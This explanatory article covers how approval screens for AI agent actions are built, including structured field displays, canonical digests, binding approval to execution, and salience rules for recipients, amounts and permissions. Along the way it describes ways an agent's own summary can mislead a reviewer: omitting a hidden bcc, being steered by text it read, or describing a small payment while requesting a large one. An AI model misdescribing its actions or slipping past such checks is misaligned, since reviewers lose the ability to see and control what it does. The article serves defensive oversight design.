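# Showing AI Agent Actions for Approval: Exact Fields and Diffs or Written Summaries

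## What does a reviewer see when an agent asks for approval, and who wrote it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output. It can send an email, pay an invoice, change who has access to a folder or edit a file. Many agent products wait for a person to approve or reject some of these actions before taking them. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production systems and found this kind of approval in 15.

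The reviewer cannot look at the action itself, because it has not happened yet, so they look at a screen that describes it. A language model may have written the text on that screen, or ordinary program code may have copied it from the action's own data. Where the text came from matters a good deal for how much anyone can rely on the reviewer's approval.

### From the model's output to the action

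A language model only produces output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". An application's developer declares a set of tools, which are named functions such as `send_email`, and gives each one a schema that specifies which arguments it accepts and their types. An argument is a single named input, such as the subject line. The model requests an action by outputting a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments. The agent runtime, the ordinary software around the model, receives the call, runs the function and passes the result back to the model.

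Approval happens after the runtime receives the agent's call and before it runs it. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, the runtime saves the complete call, sends a request to whoever has the authority to approve it, and pauses that line of work. If the approver agrees, the runtime reloads the saved call and resumes from the same point, so no parameter can change in the meantime. If the approver refuses, the agent receives a structured refusal with the reason. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a variant in which the agent submits a draft, such as an email, that the reviewer can accept or edit in a browser. In either case, approval is meaningful only if the runtime executes the action the reviewer saw, a guarantee called binding.

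What the reviewer sees depends on the renderer, the code that displays a tool call or file change on screen. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call and that applications should show a tool's inputs before sending them, but it doesn't prescribe a particular interface. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten agent runtimes and found that every one with structured arguments leaves the rendering to the developer who builds on it. In a code sample from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the message for a pending approval has a text field named `action_summary` and an object named `parameters` that contains the call's data. The interface's developer decides which of these the reviewer sees.

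For edits, the renderer usually produces a diff, a computed list of the lines or fields that differ between two versions. If an agent rewrites a 400-line configuration file to change one line, the diff shows the old line and the new one and leaves out the other 399. Diffs also work for records, so a change to someone's access might appear as `role: viewer → editor`.

### One email on four screens

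Suppose Tom, who works in sales, tells an agent to send the September invoices to a customer, Ruth Adler. The model emits a call to `send_email` with Ruth's address in the "to" field and an address at another company in the "bcc" (blind copy) field, so Ruth will not see that anyone else received the message. There may be a good reason for the copy, such as an outside bookkeeper who receives all invoices, but Tom can only consider whether it should be sent if he knows about it.

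The approval screen might show a sentence by the agent:

> I'll send the September invoices to Ruth Adler, as you asked.

The model wrote every word of this. All of it is true, and the bcc is missing.

The screen might instead show the call as raw JSON, the text format in which programs commonly exchange data. The layout follows Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), with a tool name and an object of arguments:

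```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "ruth.adler@brandt.example",
    "bcc": "accounts@northmere.example",
    "subject": "September invoices",
    "body": "Hi Ruth, the September invoices are attached. Tom",
    "attachment": "september.xlsx"
  }
}
```

The tool's developer chose the names on the left when writing the schema, and the model generated the values on the right. A library routine added the brackets and quotation marks, and nobody wrote a description. A reviewer can find the bcc only by reading through the formatting and knowing what the word means.

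A programmer can also write a sentence with empty slots and let code fill them from the call:

> Send an email to **ruth.adler@brandt.example**, with a blind copy to **accounts@northmere.example**. Subject: "**September invoices**". Attached: **september.xlsx**.

The programmer wrote the connecting words once, for every call to this tool, and code copied in the values from the model's call. The result reads like prose, but it is a structured display because fixed code produces it from the call's data, and the same call always gives the same screen. This template also has a gap, since it has no slot for the email's body. The gap is the same on every call, so a tester who submits one email with all fields filled in will find it, whereas the agent's sentence can mention the bcc on one call and omit it on another.

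Last, the renderer can print a labelled list:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Send email |
| To | ruth.adler@brandt.example |
| Bcc (hidden from other recipients) | accounts@northmere.example |
| Subject | "September invoices" |
| Body | "Hi Ruth, the September invoices are attached. Tom" |
| Attachment | september.xlsx |

A programmer wrote the labels, including the remark about hidden recipients and the words "Send email", which the code displays in place of the tool name. The model again wrote the values, which the code copies unchanged. Kodathala and colleagues show this type of card for a similar email. The card's title names both recipients, each argument appears with its type, and the agent's explanation is in a separate box, marked as untrusted text that may be false.

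### The argument against self-description

Approval exists to check the agent, so the reviewer needs information that does not come from the agent. A description written by the agent does not meet this need, however well it reads.

Suppose the model confused two customers named Ruth and put the wrong one's address into the call. The same confusion will probably shape the sentence describing the call, which will name Ruth Adler and so match Tom's request. The sentence helps Tom check the call only to the extent that a different call would have produced a different sentence. If the agent is equally likely to write "I'll send the September invoices to Ruth Adler" whether or not the call includes the blind copy, then by Bayes' rule reading it should not change the odds Tom gives to a hidden recipient.

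Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that coding agents' approval dialogs carry the agent's own description of its action. Weng proposes that separate software, which the agent cannot alter, should observe the real action, generate the approval screen from it, and show the agent's text only under a label that marks it as untrusted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) addresses the same concern by having people who review such systems ask whether any authorization depends on the model being truthful about its intent. The paper counts this among the questions that have no satisfactory answer yet for most deployments.

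The model chooses the field values as well as writing the summary, but the field values are part of the action. If the model puts a different address in the bcc field, the email goes to that address, regardless of what the model wrote in the summary. A reviewer who reads the fields is therefore checking the action itself rather than the model's description of it. Field values can still mislead when they are themselves descriptive, since a filename like "september.xlsx" does not establish what the file contains. More generally, the effect of a call (what changes in the world when it runs) can differ from what its arguments suggest.

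Descriptions can be bad for three reasons, each with a different remedy. Some are wrong through honest error, as with the two Ruths. Others are incomplete, because every summary leaves something out and the model happened to drop a detail the reviewer needed. Text that the agent has read, such as a web page or an incoming message, can also steer the description, and both Weng and Kodathala and colleagues document the risk that the reviewer then approves something other than what the screen described. Better models should make honest errors rarer, and an instruction to name every recipient would help prevent omissions, but neither is much protection against manipulation. A structured display works the same way whatever the cause, because code copies the bcc address into it even if the agent didn't mention it. The display cannot correct the call itself, so if the agent has chosen the wrong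 Ruth, her address will appear in the field list and Tom has to notice the mistake.

None of this makes the agent's text worthless. The fields contain no reasons. "Copied to the bookkeeper under your standing instruction" would give Tom something to verify, and nothing in the call's arguments would have told him that. The trouble is that a stated reason can be wrong as well: Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, point to research in which models' explanations left out factors that had influenced their answers. Their own design breaks the explanation into typed claims about the operation, the resource, the destination and the amounts, and a server compares these with facts that it holds independently, including a record of what the user asked for. For amounts the rule is

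amount in the call ≤ amount declared in the explanation ≤ amount the user's request allows.

A payment of 900 fails the comparison if its explanation lists a maximum of 500, even if the user had allowed 1,000. In this scheme, a contradiction blocks the call, and the call goes to a person if evidence is missing or uncertain. The prose part of the explanation is advisory and can never expand what the agent is allowed to do.

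### A second model as the writer

A separate model could describe the call instead of the acting agent, which would fix part of the problem. The second model need not see the conversation in which the two Ruths got mixed up, and if it is given the call's data, that data includes the bcc address. Its mistakes should be less closely tied to the agent's, which would make it a more useful check.

The output is still a free-text summary, though. Unlike a template's output, it can vary between two runs on the same call, and it can omit the bcc to shorten a sentence. The second model's input also includes the email's body, which the agent wrote or copied from somewhere. Wang and colleagues write that whatever can influence an agent can potentially influence a model that judges its actions, so using one language model to guard another creates a circular dependency. They allow that a tightly constrained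 judge may suit narrow, structured inputs, but they doubt its use on arbitrary text. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model that only describes actions. If so, a second model is safest on short calls with clear fields, which a template could describe without a model.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies a display that combines the earlier steps of an agent's work into a statement of what the next action would bring about. The paper warns that this statement is "a new point of trust", and that reviewers could accept a wrong but confident one without checking it. It requires every claim to link to evidence the reviewer can inspect, and any gaps in the record to be shown. The paper leaves to a further study whether reviewers would catch deliberately false summaries.

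### Exact and unreadable

Exact fields have an equally important weakness, which is that they don't inform reviewers who can't understand them. Tom may never have seen JSON. Even the tidy field list becomes hard to read with sixty recipients and a three-thousand-word body, and a sentence such as "sends the price list to every customer in Germany" may then tell him more than the complete data would. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* asks of each high-consequence action whether a non-expert could understand from the approval what authority they are lending, and many accurate screens would fail that test.

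A coding agent's actions are harder to review than an email call, which has fields that ordinary people recognise. They are often shell commands, network requests or file writes. Weng calls the distance between such an event and its human meaning a semantic gap. Code has to decode the event before anyone can review it, and no decoder handles every case, so some actions should be marked as uninspectable. According to Wang and colleagues, a single request to refactor a login module can also trigger dozens of approval prompts, which turns users into "OK-button machines".

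Some facts a reviewer needs are not in the call. Suppose the agent had filled september.xlsx an hour earlier with data from a restricted folder. Reading the folder was permitted, and so is emailing Ruth, but the combination is a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* concludes that designers should organise the evidence for reviewers, not just expose it, because a reviewer with a bare log still has to work out what happened. In its experiment, organising the evidence reduced unsafe approvals further than exposing it alone, though with wide uncertainty.

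This is a good argument against raw data but a weaker one for model-written text, because a filled-in template is also readable and contains no generated description. Fixed code can count recipients, group them by company and list those outside the organization first. Readability and exactness conflict when the material is long, such as an attached forty-page contract, and no programmer can write a template for it in advance. The reviewer may then have to choose between a summary that could be wrong and the exact text, which they won't read.

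### Faithfulness and comprehension

Faithfulness and comprehension are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the screen represents the call. Kodathala and colleagues define a strict version, called trusted rendering, in which trusted code computes every element of the screen from the call, except for one region labelled as the agent's explanation, and two different calls never produce the same screen. A program can test much of this on thousands of invented calls without human participants. Only a study with people can test comprehension, such as whether Tom can correctly say who will receive the invoices after reading the screen.

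The technical work on structured displays has mostly ensured that reviewers are shown the action accurately. Weng acknowledges that the mechanism guarantees "fidelity of presentation, not comprehension". Zhu and Wang exclude the operator's understanding from their evaluation, and Kodathala and colleagues report no data from human subjects.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, such as outputs, changes and logs, and were often unsure what else the agents were doing. They decided on permission requests based on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how familiar the agent was and what environment it ran in. A list of the call's arguments covers only some of these factors. The participants also read code for a living,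 so a general audience would probably understand less from the same screens.

Tom's case shows that an approval request can have either property without the other. He understands the agent's sentence, but it leaves him with a false belief about where the email will go. With the JSON, he may click "yes" without noticing the bcc line. Either would be a failure of the approval, but the sentence is worse because it leaves out the second address, which Tom could have found in the JSON by reading more carefully.

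## How is an approval display built from a tool call's schema?

Tom could have found the blind copy in the JSON, but nothing had prepared the data for reading. A structured display uses a program to do this. The program takes the agent's call, checks it against the tool's schema, rewrites its values in a standard form, identifies the type of action, and computes a short fingerprint of the result before drawing the screen. If Tom approves, the program runs the call it stored, regardless of what the agent sends in the meantime.

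Kodathala and colleagues have built a complete version of this pipeline, called ASU (Agent Step-Up). They describe the design as deliberately conventional and claim no new cryptography. Most of the steps below follow ASU, and I describe other designs where they differ.

### Intercepting the call

The code that builds the display must run where the agent can't change or bypass it. ASU is a gateway that runs on a separate machine and holds the credentials for the mail server, the payment service and other services. The agent has only a session token. To send Tom's email, it must submit the call to the gateway, optionally with an explanation. The gateway then applies its policy to allow the call, deny it or refer it to a person. If a person has to decide, the agent receives only an opaque identifier. The gateway serves the approval card directly to Tom's phone, so the agent never handles the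 card's text or Tom's answer.

*SUDP* (2026), a protocol that lets agents use passwords and keys without holding them, divides the work in a similar way. A custodian keeps the secret and performs the single operation the user authorised. *Faramesh* (2026) puts a mandatory boundary between an agent's reasoning and every action that has an effect.

On a developer's laptop the boundary is harder to build, because a coding agent can open files and network connections directly. Weng's design relies on the operating system to route every shell command, network request and file write through the software that renders approvals. The prototype depends on this confinement but does not enforce it. If an agent has another route to the mail server, it can send email without the user seeing the `send_email` card, however accurate the card is.

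An agent that works through web pages may send an email by clicking a button instead of calling `send_email`. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) use the form behind the button in place of a schema, although a third party wrote the form. Their browser takes the destination domain, recipient, amount and file from the pending action and ignores the button's label, which the page's author controls. It then draws the card in its own frame, where the page can't alter it.

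### Schema, normal values and effect class

All five arguments in Tom's email are strings as far as JSON is concerned. A renderer needs finer types than that, since it can't count recipients unless it knows that `bcc` holds one. A schema written with the display in mind would produce this:

| Argument | Declared type | Value in the call | Value after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `to` | recipient | ruth.adler@brandt.example | unchanged |
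| `bcc` | recipient | accounts@northmere.example | unchanged |
| `subject` | text | September invoices | unchanged |
| `body` | text | Hi Ruth, the September invoices are attached. Tom | unchanged |
| `attachment` | path | september.xlsx | /home/tom/sales/september.xlsx |

The schema should also be closed, meaning the gateway rejects any argument the schema doesn't list. Suppose the mail function accepts a `reply_to` address but the developer forgot to declare it. With an open schema, the call would go through, a renderer with no slot for `reply_to` might leave it out, and Ruth's answer could go to an address Tom never saw. ASU denies such a call. Developers who use JSON Schema, a common language for these declarations, can do the same by setting `additionalProperties` to false. ASU also permits at most one amount and one currency per call and never adds amounts together, so the reviewer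 has at most one figure to check.

ASU next normalises the values so that equivalent ones are written the same way. It makes file paths absolute, and it follows symbolic links (files that point to other files) when the gateway runs on the machine that executes the call. It puts email addresses in lower case and converts international domain names to a plain-ASCII encoding, which makes non-Latin letters that resemble Latin ones easy to spot. It cuts web addresses down to scheme, host, port and path, and rejects any that contain a username. It keeps shell commands as lists of separate arguments, because a single string can be split into arguments in more than one way.

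All of these rewrites depend on the old and new forms doing the same thing, which they may not. For instance, the part of a web address after the question mark can carry data, so dropping it from the display is safe only if the request that runs drops it too. A gateway that executes the normalised call, as ASU does, should avoid this mismatch, but it breaks requests that needed the missing part.

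Amounts of money need their own convention because a model might write nine hundred euros as 900, "900.00" or 90000 cents. If the screen showed 90000 without a unit, the amount would look a hundred times too large. In the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's specification for purchases by agents, the amount is a single integer field. If the schema fixes the unit as cents and names the currency, the renderer can put the decimal point in the right place.

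Last, the gateway looks up the tool's effect class. ASU has eight classes: read, write, delete, send, pay, execute, network and administration. `send_email`, for example, belongs to "send". A configuration file assigns the class, so the model can't influence it. The class supplies the verb in the card's title and helps determine whether the policy requires a person's approval. Because the class is set per tool, not per call, a tool that can both read and delete records presumably has to be split in two or given the more dangerous class.

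### The canonical form and its digest

The gateway now has what Kodathala and colleagues call an effect descriptor. It contains the tool, the effect class, the typed arguments and a list of all targets, along with the user, session and agent, the claimed origin of the request, and the times at which it starts and expires. If q is the tool call together with its context, then

Δ = Canon(q)

h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

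where Δ is the descriptor and h is its digest, the fingerprint mentioned above. The agent's explanation is never part of Δ, so rewording it changes neither h nor what runs.

JCS is there because JSON allows many spellings of the same data. Fields can come in any order, spaces are optional, and 4.5 and 4.50 are the same number. People don't care, but a hash function gives a different result for each spelling. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define one spelling, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. It removes the whitespace between elements, sorts field names at every level, leaves the order of lists alone, writes numbers the way JavaScript does, uses fixed escape codes inside strings and encodes the result as UTF-8. It also forbids an object to have two fields with the same name. Tom's arguments, which are the part of Δ that concerns him most, come out like this before the gateway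 adds their types:

```json
{"attachment":"/home/tom/sales/september.xlsx","bcc":"accounts@northmere.example","body":"Hi Ruth, the September invoices are attached. Tom","subject":"September invoices","to":"ruth.adler@brandt.example"}
```

Nobody has to read this text. SHA-256 turns it, like text of any length, into a digest of 64 hexadecimal characters, and there is no known way to find two texts with the same digest. Changing one letter of the bcc address changes the digest.

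JCS standardises only how JSON data is written. It doesn't identify different paths that lead to the same file, so normalisation has to come first. It also leaves Unicode text unchanged, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as a letter plus an accent look identical but hash differently. Large numbers are a worse problem because JCS treats JSON numbers as double-precision values, which are reliable for whole numbers only up to 9,007,199,254,740,991. Account number 9,007,199,254,740,993 would become 9,007,199,254,740,992, so two different accounts would share a digest. Rundgren and colleagues require numbers like these to be stored as strings, and they note that floating point is also unsuitable for money.

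Most disagreements about the canonical form are only a nuisance. Kodathala and colleagues report that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's format, and that three of five samples would therefore hash differently in a checker written in another language. The checker would then reject a valid approval. It is more dangerous for two different calls to share a canonical form, because approving either call then approves both.

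A digest also covers only the data that went into it. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft format for records of agents' decisions, combines SHA-256 and JCS in the same way, but its inputs are the agent's identifier, the type of action, the required scope and a timestamp. Those inputs suit a digest meant to match the records of two systems that judged the same action. The digest wouldn't work for binding Tom's approval, because it leaves out the recipients.

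### Different calls, different screens

A folder-sharing tool might have an argument called `public`. The boolean `true` opens the folder to everyone, while the server might reject the string `"true"` or interpret it in its own way. A renderer that omits the quotation marks prints `public: true` for both. The two calls have different digests, so the runtime will execute the one that was approved, but the reviewer can't tell which one that is.

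Rendering therefore has to be injective, which means that different descriptors always give different screens:

if Δ₁ ≠ Δ₂, then R(Δ₁) ≠ R(Δ₂)

where R is the renderer. ASU's answer to the example is to put quotation marks around strings and print each value's type, and an automated test checks that distinct digests give distinct cards.

Punctuation can also make different calls look the same. *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026), an Internet-Draft for signed approval tokens, gives the example of one parameter `a` with the value `b&c=d`, and two parameters `a` and `c` with the values `b` and `d`. Joined without escaping, both become `a=b&c=d`. The draft prevents this by putting a backslash before any separator inside a name or value. In the text for the human reader, however, it prints each parameter on its own line as a name, a colon and a value, without escaping colons. Different sets of parameters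 are therefore guaranteed to produce different text only if parameter names never contain a colon followed by a space. A closed schema with ordinary names meets this condition.

Injectivity is easy to satisfy formally. ASU's card prints the digest, which makes it differ from every other card even if the rest is blank. Almost nobody compares 64-character codes by eye, so a sensible test would remove the digest line first. Even then, two screens can differ without anyone noticing, as when the digit 1 replaces the letter l in an address.

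Long values are also a problem because they don't fit on a phone screen. ASU shortens them, adds a warning line and provides a control that expands the full text. If two contracts differ only on page nine, a reviewer will see the difference only by expanding the text and reading that page.

### Six rules for the card

Kodathala and colleagues draw up six rules for what the card shows, each of which closes off a way of misleading the reader.

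1. The card quotes and types every value. This keeps `true` and `"true"` apart, as above.

2. The card makes invisible characters visible. Unicode has characters with no shape at all and others that alter the order in which text appears. ASU replaces anything outside a list of printable characters with a visible code, and it collapses long blank stretches into a marker with a count. A reviewer who has read a value can then be confident of having read all of it.

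3. Names that the agent chose stay in a separate section, each with the prefix `arg.`. This protects the card's own labels, so that a heading such as "Target" can only come from the gateway. The rule should matter most for tools without a closed schema, where an agent can invent argument names.

4. Every recipient, account, web address and path counts as a target, and the title lists all of them. Nothing gets a less prominent place because it arrived in an argument with an obscure name. Tom may not know what "bcc" means, but he can see two email addresses in a title where he expected one.

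5. The card flags inline code. When a command hands program text to an interpreter such as `bash` or `python`, the command's name reveals almost nothing and the effect depends on the text. The flag warns the reviewer that this particular string is a program.

6. The agent's explanation stays collapsed until the reviewer opens it, under a label saying that it is untrusted. The reviewer meets the fields first.

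For Tom's email, a card built on these rules could look like this:

```text
SEND  [send_email]
To targets:  "ruth.adler@brandt.example"
             "accounts@northmere.example"
With file:   "/home/tom/sales/september.xlsx"

Risk note:   2 recipients

Arguments
  arg.to          "ruth.adler@brandt.example"       recipient
  arg.bcc         "accounts@northmere.example"      recipient
  arg.subject     "September invoices"              text
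  arg.body        "Hi Ruth, the September invoices
                   are attached. Tom"               text
  arg.attachment  "/home/tom/sales/september.xlsx"  path

Requested for     Tom
Origin            user request (agent's claim, unverified)
Expires           in 5 minutes
Digest            (64 characters)

[+] Explanation by the agent. UNTRUSTED.
```

The arguments here are in the order people read an email, whereas the canonical form lists them alphabetically, with the attachment first and Ruth last. Because the digest comes from Δ, the renderer can use any fixed order that suits the reader. It could also replace `arg.bcc` with the plainer label from the earlier card, "hidden from other recipients". This would be safe because a developer writes the label once in the schema and the model can't change it.

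The "Origin" line shows a limit of this approach. The gateway can't verify that Tom asked for the email, because its only evidence is the agent's claim, so the card marks the claim as unverified. Kodathala and colleagues don't count this line as a defence.

### Executing what Tom approved

Tom approves with a passkey, a cryptographic key on his phone that he unlocks with a fingerprint or a code. The phone signs a short challenge, which the gateway computes from h, the approval's identifier, a single-use random number, and the limits of any standing permission Tom grants by ticking "allow similar". When the agent returns with the approval's identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored Δ. If the agent resubmits the arguments and their digest differs, the gateway reports a mismatch and runs nothing.

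This only works if the gateway can execute the call itself. A browser can't store a click in the same way, because the page may change between Tom's approval and the click. Irshad and colleagues therefore have the browser read the pending action again just before it acts and compare it with the one Tom approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also calls for a fresh check whenever arguments change after review. Running the stored copy seems better where possible, since it leaves no gap between the check and the action. But the digest covers the attachment's path, so someone could still edit the spreadsheet after Tom approves unless the descriptor also includes a hash of the file's contents.

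Binding also has to cover every screen where a person can approve a call. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from a software project, describes a system in which one approval screen checked a digest of what the reviewer had seen and another returned no digest. It also reports that the software could execute a destructive call after failing to record who had approved it.

Designers disagree about whether the signature should cover the screen as well as the action. Thallapelly's tokens contain one digest of the action and another of the displayed text, and the party that executes the action must refuse a token without the second digest. The design in Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, a documentation page for agent software, hashes everything the approver was given, including the agent's stated intent, an impact score and instructions for undoing the action, so that a later investigation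 can establish what the approver was told. ASU's signature covers the digest of the action but not the displayed text. Since fixed code derives the card from Δ, an investigator with Δ and the right version of the renderer can reproduce the trusted part of the screen, but not the agent's explanation. That seems enough for Tom's email, but it isn't enough when the question is likely to be whether an explanation misled the approver.

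### When code cannot decode the action

Weng sets a goal for coding agents' approval screens called Consent Integrity. It has four conditions that must hold for every consequential action A:

1. Truthful rendering. Trusted software computes what the person sees from A itself, and not from the agent's account of it.
2. Faithfulness. The display includes the facts about A that matter for security, even if the command disguises them. Weng lists network destinations, execution of downloaded code, reading of credentials, irreversible destruction, gains in privilege and writes outside the agent's workspace.
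3. Trusted path. The display and the answer travel over a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer.
4. Binding to execution. No other action runs under the consent that the person gave for A.

Tom's card comes close to meeting all four requirements. The gateway renders it from the call, the agent can't access the phone, and the gateway runs only the call it stored. Making the card faithful mostly takes no extra work, because the schema already defines what each field means.

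No decoder handles every command, so Weng accepts that faithfulness is unattainable for some actions, such as running a compiled program. The weaker version of Consent Integrity is therefore relative to an analyser D, the program that decodes commands. It keeps truthful rendering, trusted path and binding unchanged. The display must include every security-relevant fact that D can reliably extract, and label as uninspectable or high-risk anything that D can't classify. The aim is to prevent silent approval bypasses, which Weng defines as security-relevant actions that run after approval although the screen showed neither the relevant fact nor a warning.

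This definition is attractive because a poor analyser produces more warnings but no false reassurance. However, the guarantee's usefulness depends almost entirely on D, because the definition sets no minimum standard for the analyser. A program that decoded nothing and marked every command "uninspectable" would satisfy the definition but be useless. Weng's prototype is far better than that, yet it still marked 87% of a large collection of everyday commands as uninspectable.

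### No schema, or a field full of prose

Without a schema, the gateway can't tell which argument is a recipient and which is a remark, so it has no targets to put in the title and no basis for normalising values. ASU therefore asks a person about every call to such a tool and flags the missing schema on the card. The gateway can still print the tool's name and each argument, quoted and escaped, with the `arg.` prefix. This is essentially raw JSON made safer to read, so it would be better to write a schema for any tool that an agent uses often.

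Free-text arguments are a harder problem because even good schemas contain them. The schema for `send_email` declares `body` only as text, so the gateway handles new bank details or a promise to deliver by Friday like any other text. ASU can quote, escape and shorten the body, and offer to expand it. Fixed code could also list the links and account numbers it finds, but it can't recognise that a polite paragraph accepts an offer, so someone has to read the body.

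Text that another program will run, such as a database query or a script, needs to be decoded by software as well as read by a person. When a command runs a local script, Weng's prototype opens the file and analyses its contents, and it marks the action as uninspectable if it can't establish limits on what the script does. Tool designers can avoid some of this work by giving important values their own fields. The renderer can show the account, amount and currency separately if a call to `pay_invoice` has a field for each, but it can't easily do so if a call to `bank_request` describes the same payment in one long string.

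### What the proofs assume

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that tries to prove properties of a protocol for any number of sessions. In their model the agent is the attacker. It chooses every call and every explanation, and it sees everything the gateway sends back. All 53 statements they tested came out as they expected, including some that they expected to fail. The positive results rest on three hypotheses:

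- H1: the reviewer decides from the card's trusted fields and not from the agent's explanation.
- H2: only the holder of the device can register a user's first passkey.
- H3: the page is honest, so the card it shows is the one that matches the challenge it passes on for signing.

The stronger the claim, the more of these it needs:

| Claim | Hypotheses needed |
|---|---|
| Each approval leads to at most one execution | none |
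| Tom's passkey signed the digest of the call that ran | H2 |
| Tom approved the call that ran | H1, H2 and H3 |

The researchers removed the hypotheses one at a time, and each time Tamarin found an attack. Without H1, the agent can describe a small payment while requesting a large one, and Tom approves because he believes the description. The claim about the passkey still holds, because the passkey did sign the digest of the large payment. A valid signature is therefore evidence that Tom's key signed the payment, but it is evidence that Tom knowingly approved it only if H1 and H3 hold.

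H3 matters because the phone's authenticator signs the challenge without displaying it, so Tom has to trust the page in front of him. The agent can't alter that page, but anyone who took over the gateway's website could show one card and collect a signature for another. Thallapelly's draft also depends on the display. To reduce that dependence, it has the device report whether its software is intact. It also forbids anyone who checks a token from treating the display digest as proof of comprehension or legal consent.

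The proofs don't cover every part of the system. Injective rendering is an assumption of the model, and the evidence for it is the automated test on the code. The model also leaves out any free text that a standing permission allows to vary. H1 is a prediction about people, so the proofs can't establish it. Collapsing the explanation probably makes H1 more likely to hold, but Tom can still open the box, read a plausible sentence and read no further.

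## Which fields should stand out, and by what rules?

A reviewer who gets twenty approval requests in an afternoon will probably read only the title and one or two values on each card before pressing a button. The card's designer has to decide in advance which values the reviewer sees first. This is done with salience rules, which are fixed rules that make a risky field or value stand out. If a model chose the emphasis for each call instead, it could leave the important field plain.

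In most calls, the interface should emphasize the fields that show who receives something, how much money moves, where data goes and whose access changes.

### Recipients

Besides listing every recipient, a good card marks the ones that most need checking. For Tom's email, the list might look like this:

```text
To    ruth.adler@brandt.example       external, 14 earlier emails
Bcc   accounts@northmere.example      external, FIRST EMAIL
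      (hidden from other recipients)
```

Tom sells to other companies, so "external" appears on nearly all his cards and he will soon stop noticing it. "First email" is rarer and more useful to him. "External" would also be useful for someone in payroll who writes almost only to colleagues. Kodathala and colleagues apply their first-time check to every target in the call, so it covers addresses in the bcc field as well as the "to" field.

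The agent must not be able to edit the history that check uses. If the code looked in Tom's address book and the agent could add contacts, a stranger could appear as a known recipient. The gateway's log of executed calls is safer, but an address stops being new after one mistaken approval, so showing "1 earlier email, today" is better than showing no mark.

If a message has sixty recipients, the card can show grouped counts with the new addresses first, such as "3 new addresses, 9 at brandt.example, 48 colleagues". The counts should add up to the total, so the reviewer knows the groups cover everyone. A mailing list is one address that reaches many people, so the card should show its member count if the code can look it up.

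### Amounts

An amount should appear with its currency and in a fixed number format, such as "EUR 1,200.00", because "1.200" means twelve hundred to a German reader and slightly more than one to a British reader.

For a batch, the card should also show the total, because thirty invoices can each look ordinary and still add up to 41,000 euros. Showing the number of payments and the largest one also helps, and each currency should have its own total. Credits should be kept separate from payments. Otherwise, a batch with a payment of 4,300 and an incoming credit of 4,000 would show a net figure of only 300, although 4,300 leaves the account.

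When a reviewer grants a standing permission, the figure to stress is the most that the permission allows. ASU's "allow similar" option limits each payment, the number of uses and the total:

largest possible spend = min(number of uses × limit per payment, total limit)

Suppose Tom is approving a payment of 50 euros and ticks a box that allows ten more payments of up to 80 euros each, with a total limit of 500 euros. That limit is ten times the payment he is approving, so the screen should show it at least as prominently as the 50 euros.

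### Destinations

For a web address, the card should show the whole host name. The right-hand end identifies the owner, so `files.brandt.example` belongs to whoever controls `brandt.example`. Cutting off long names on the right would remove the part Tom needs most. For a file, the card should show the resolved path, since many folders can contain a `report.xlsx`.

An approval screen should show a bank account's identifier next to its display name. Kodathala and colleagues found that a sample card in Google's Agent Payments Protocol shows a name chosen by the merchant, while the signed payment authority refers to the merchant's identifier. Two different payees can therefore look the same on that card.

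Few people can recognise a 22-character account number, so printing it isn't enough. Code can also compare it with the account used for earlier payments and print the result, such as "same account as the last 6 payments" or "NEW ACCOUNT for this name". The full number is still there for anyone who wants to compare it with the invoice.

### Permission scopes

A permission scope is the set of resources and operations that a grant of access covers. Changing a scope is risky mainly because of what the change adds, so the card should show the difference between the old scope and the new one.

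Suppose Priya, a contractor, can read one folder of 40 files, and an agent asks to let her read and write the whole sales drive. The drive has 12,000 files, including those 40. If we treat each permission as a pair of an operation and a file, then

Before = {read} × folder, which has 40 pairs

After = {read, write} × drive, which has 24,000 pairs

Added = After \ Before, which has 23,960 pairs

The added pairs are 12,000 files that Priya can newly write and 11,960 that she can newly read. The set Before \ After is empty, so she loses nothing. A card could show this as:

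```text
CHANGE ACCESS for  "priya@larkfield.example"  (external)
Adds       write   12,000 files in Sales drive
           read    11,960 more files in Sales drive
Removes    nothing
Includes   files added later
Ends       never   (current access ends 31 October)
```

A card with only `viewer → editor` would show her new role correctly but omit that her access expands from one folder to a whole drive. The last two lines matter because the file counts cover only what is in the drive today, while the grant also covers future files and has no end date. If the new access goes to a group or to anyone with a link, the card should show how many people that includes, or that the number can't be determined.

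Code can compute this difference only if the scopes are in a structured form. OAuth, the usual standard for giving an application limited access to an account, writes scopes as short strings such as `files.read`. Code can subtract one list of strings from another, but a string like this names an operation and not a folder. RFC 9396, an extension that Kodathala and colleagues list among earlier designs for approving specific actions, lets an application send JSON objects instead:

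```json
{
  "type": "shared_drive",
  "actions": ["read", "write"],
  "identifier": "sales-drive",
  "expires": "2026-10-31"
}
```

The standard requires `type` and defines several common fields, including `actions` and `identifier`. A service can add its own fields, such as the end date here. The renderer can then compare two requests field by field.

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) use a similar comparison to decide when to ask for approval. Their software, ConLeash, describes each tool call by where it reads, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects it has. If all of these fall within a boundary the user has already approved, the call runs without a prompt. For example, if a user had allowed searches in `/project/sales/`, a later search of `/home/` would bring up a new request. On 984 recorded traces, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless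 calls and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond the permission.

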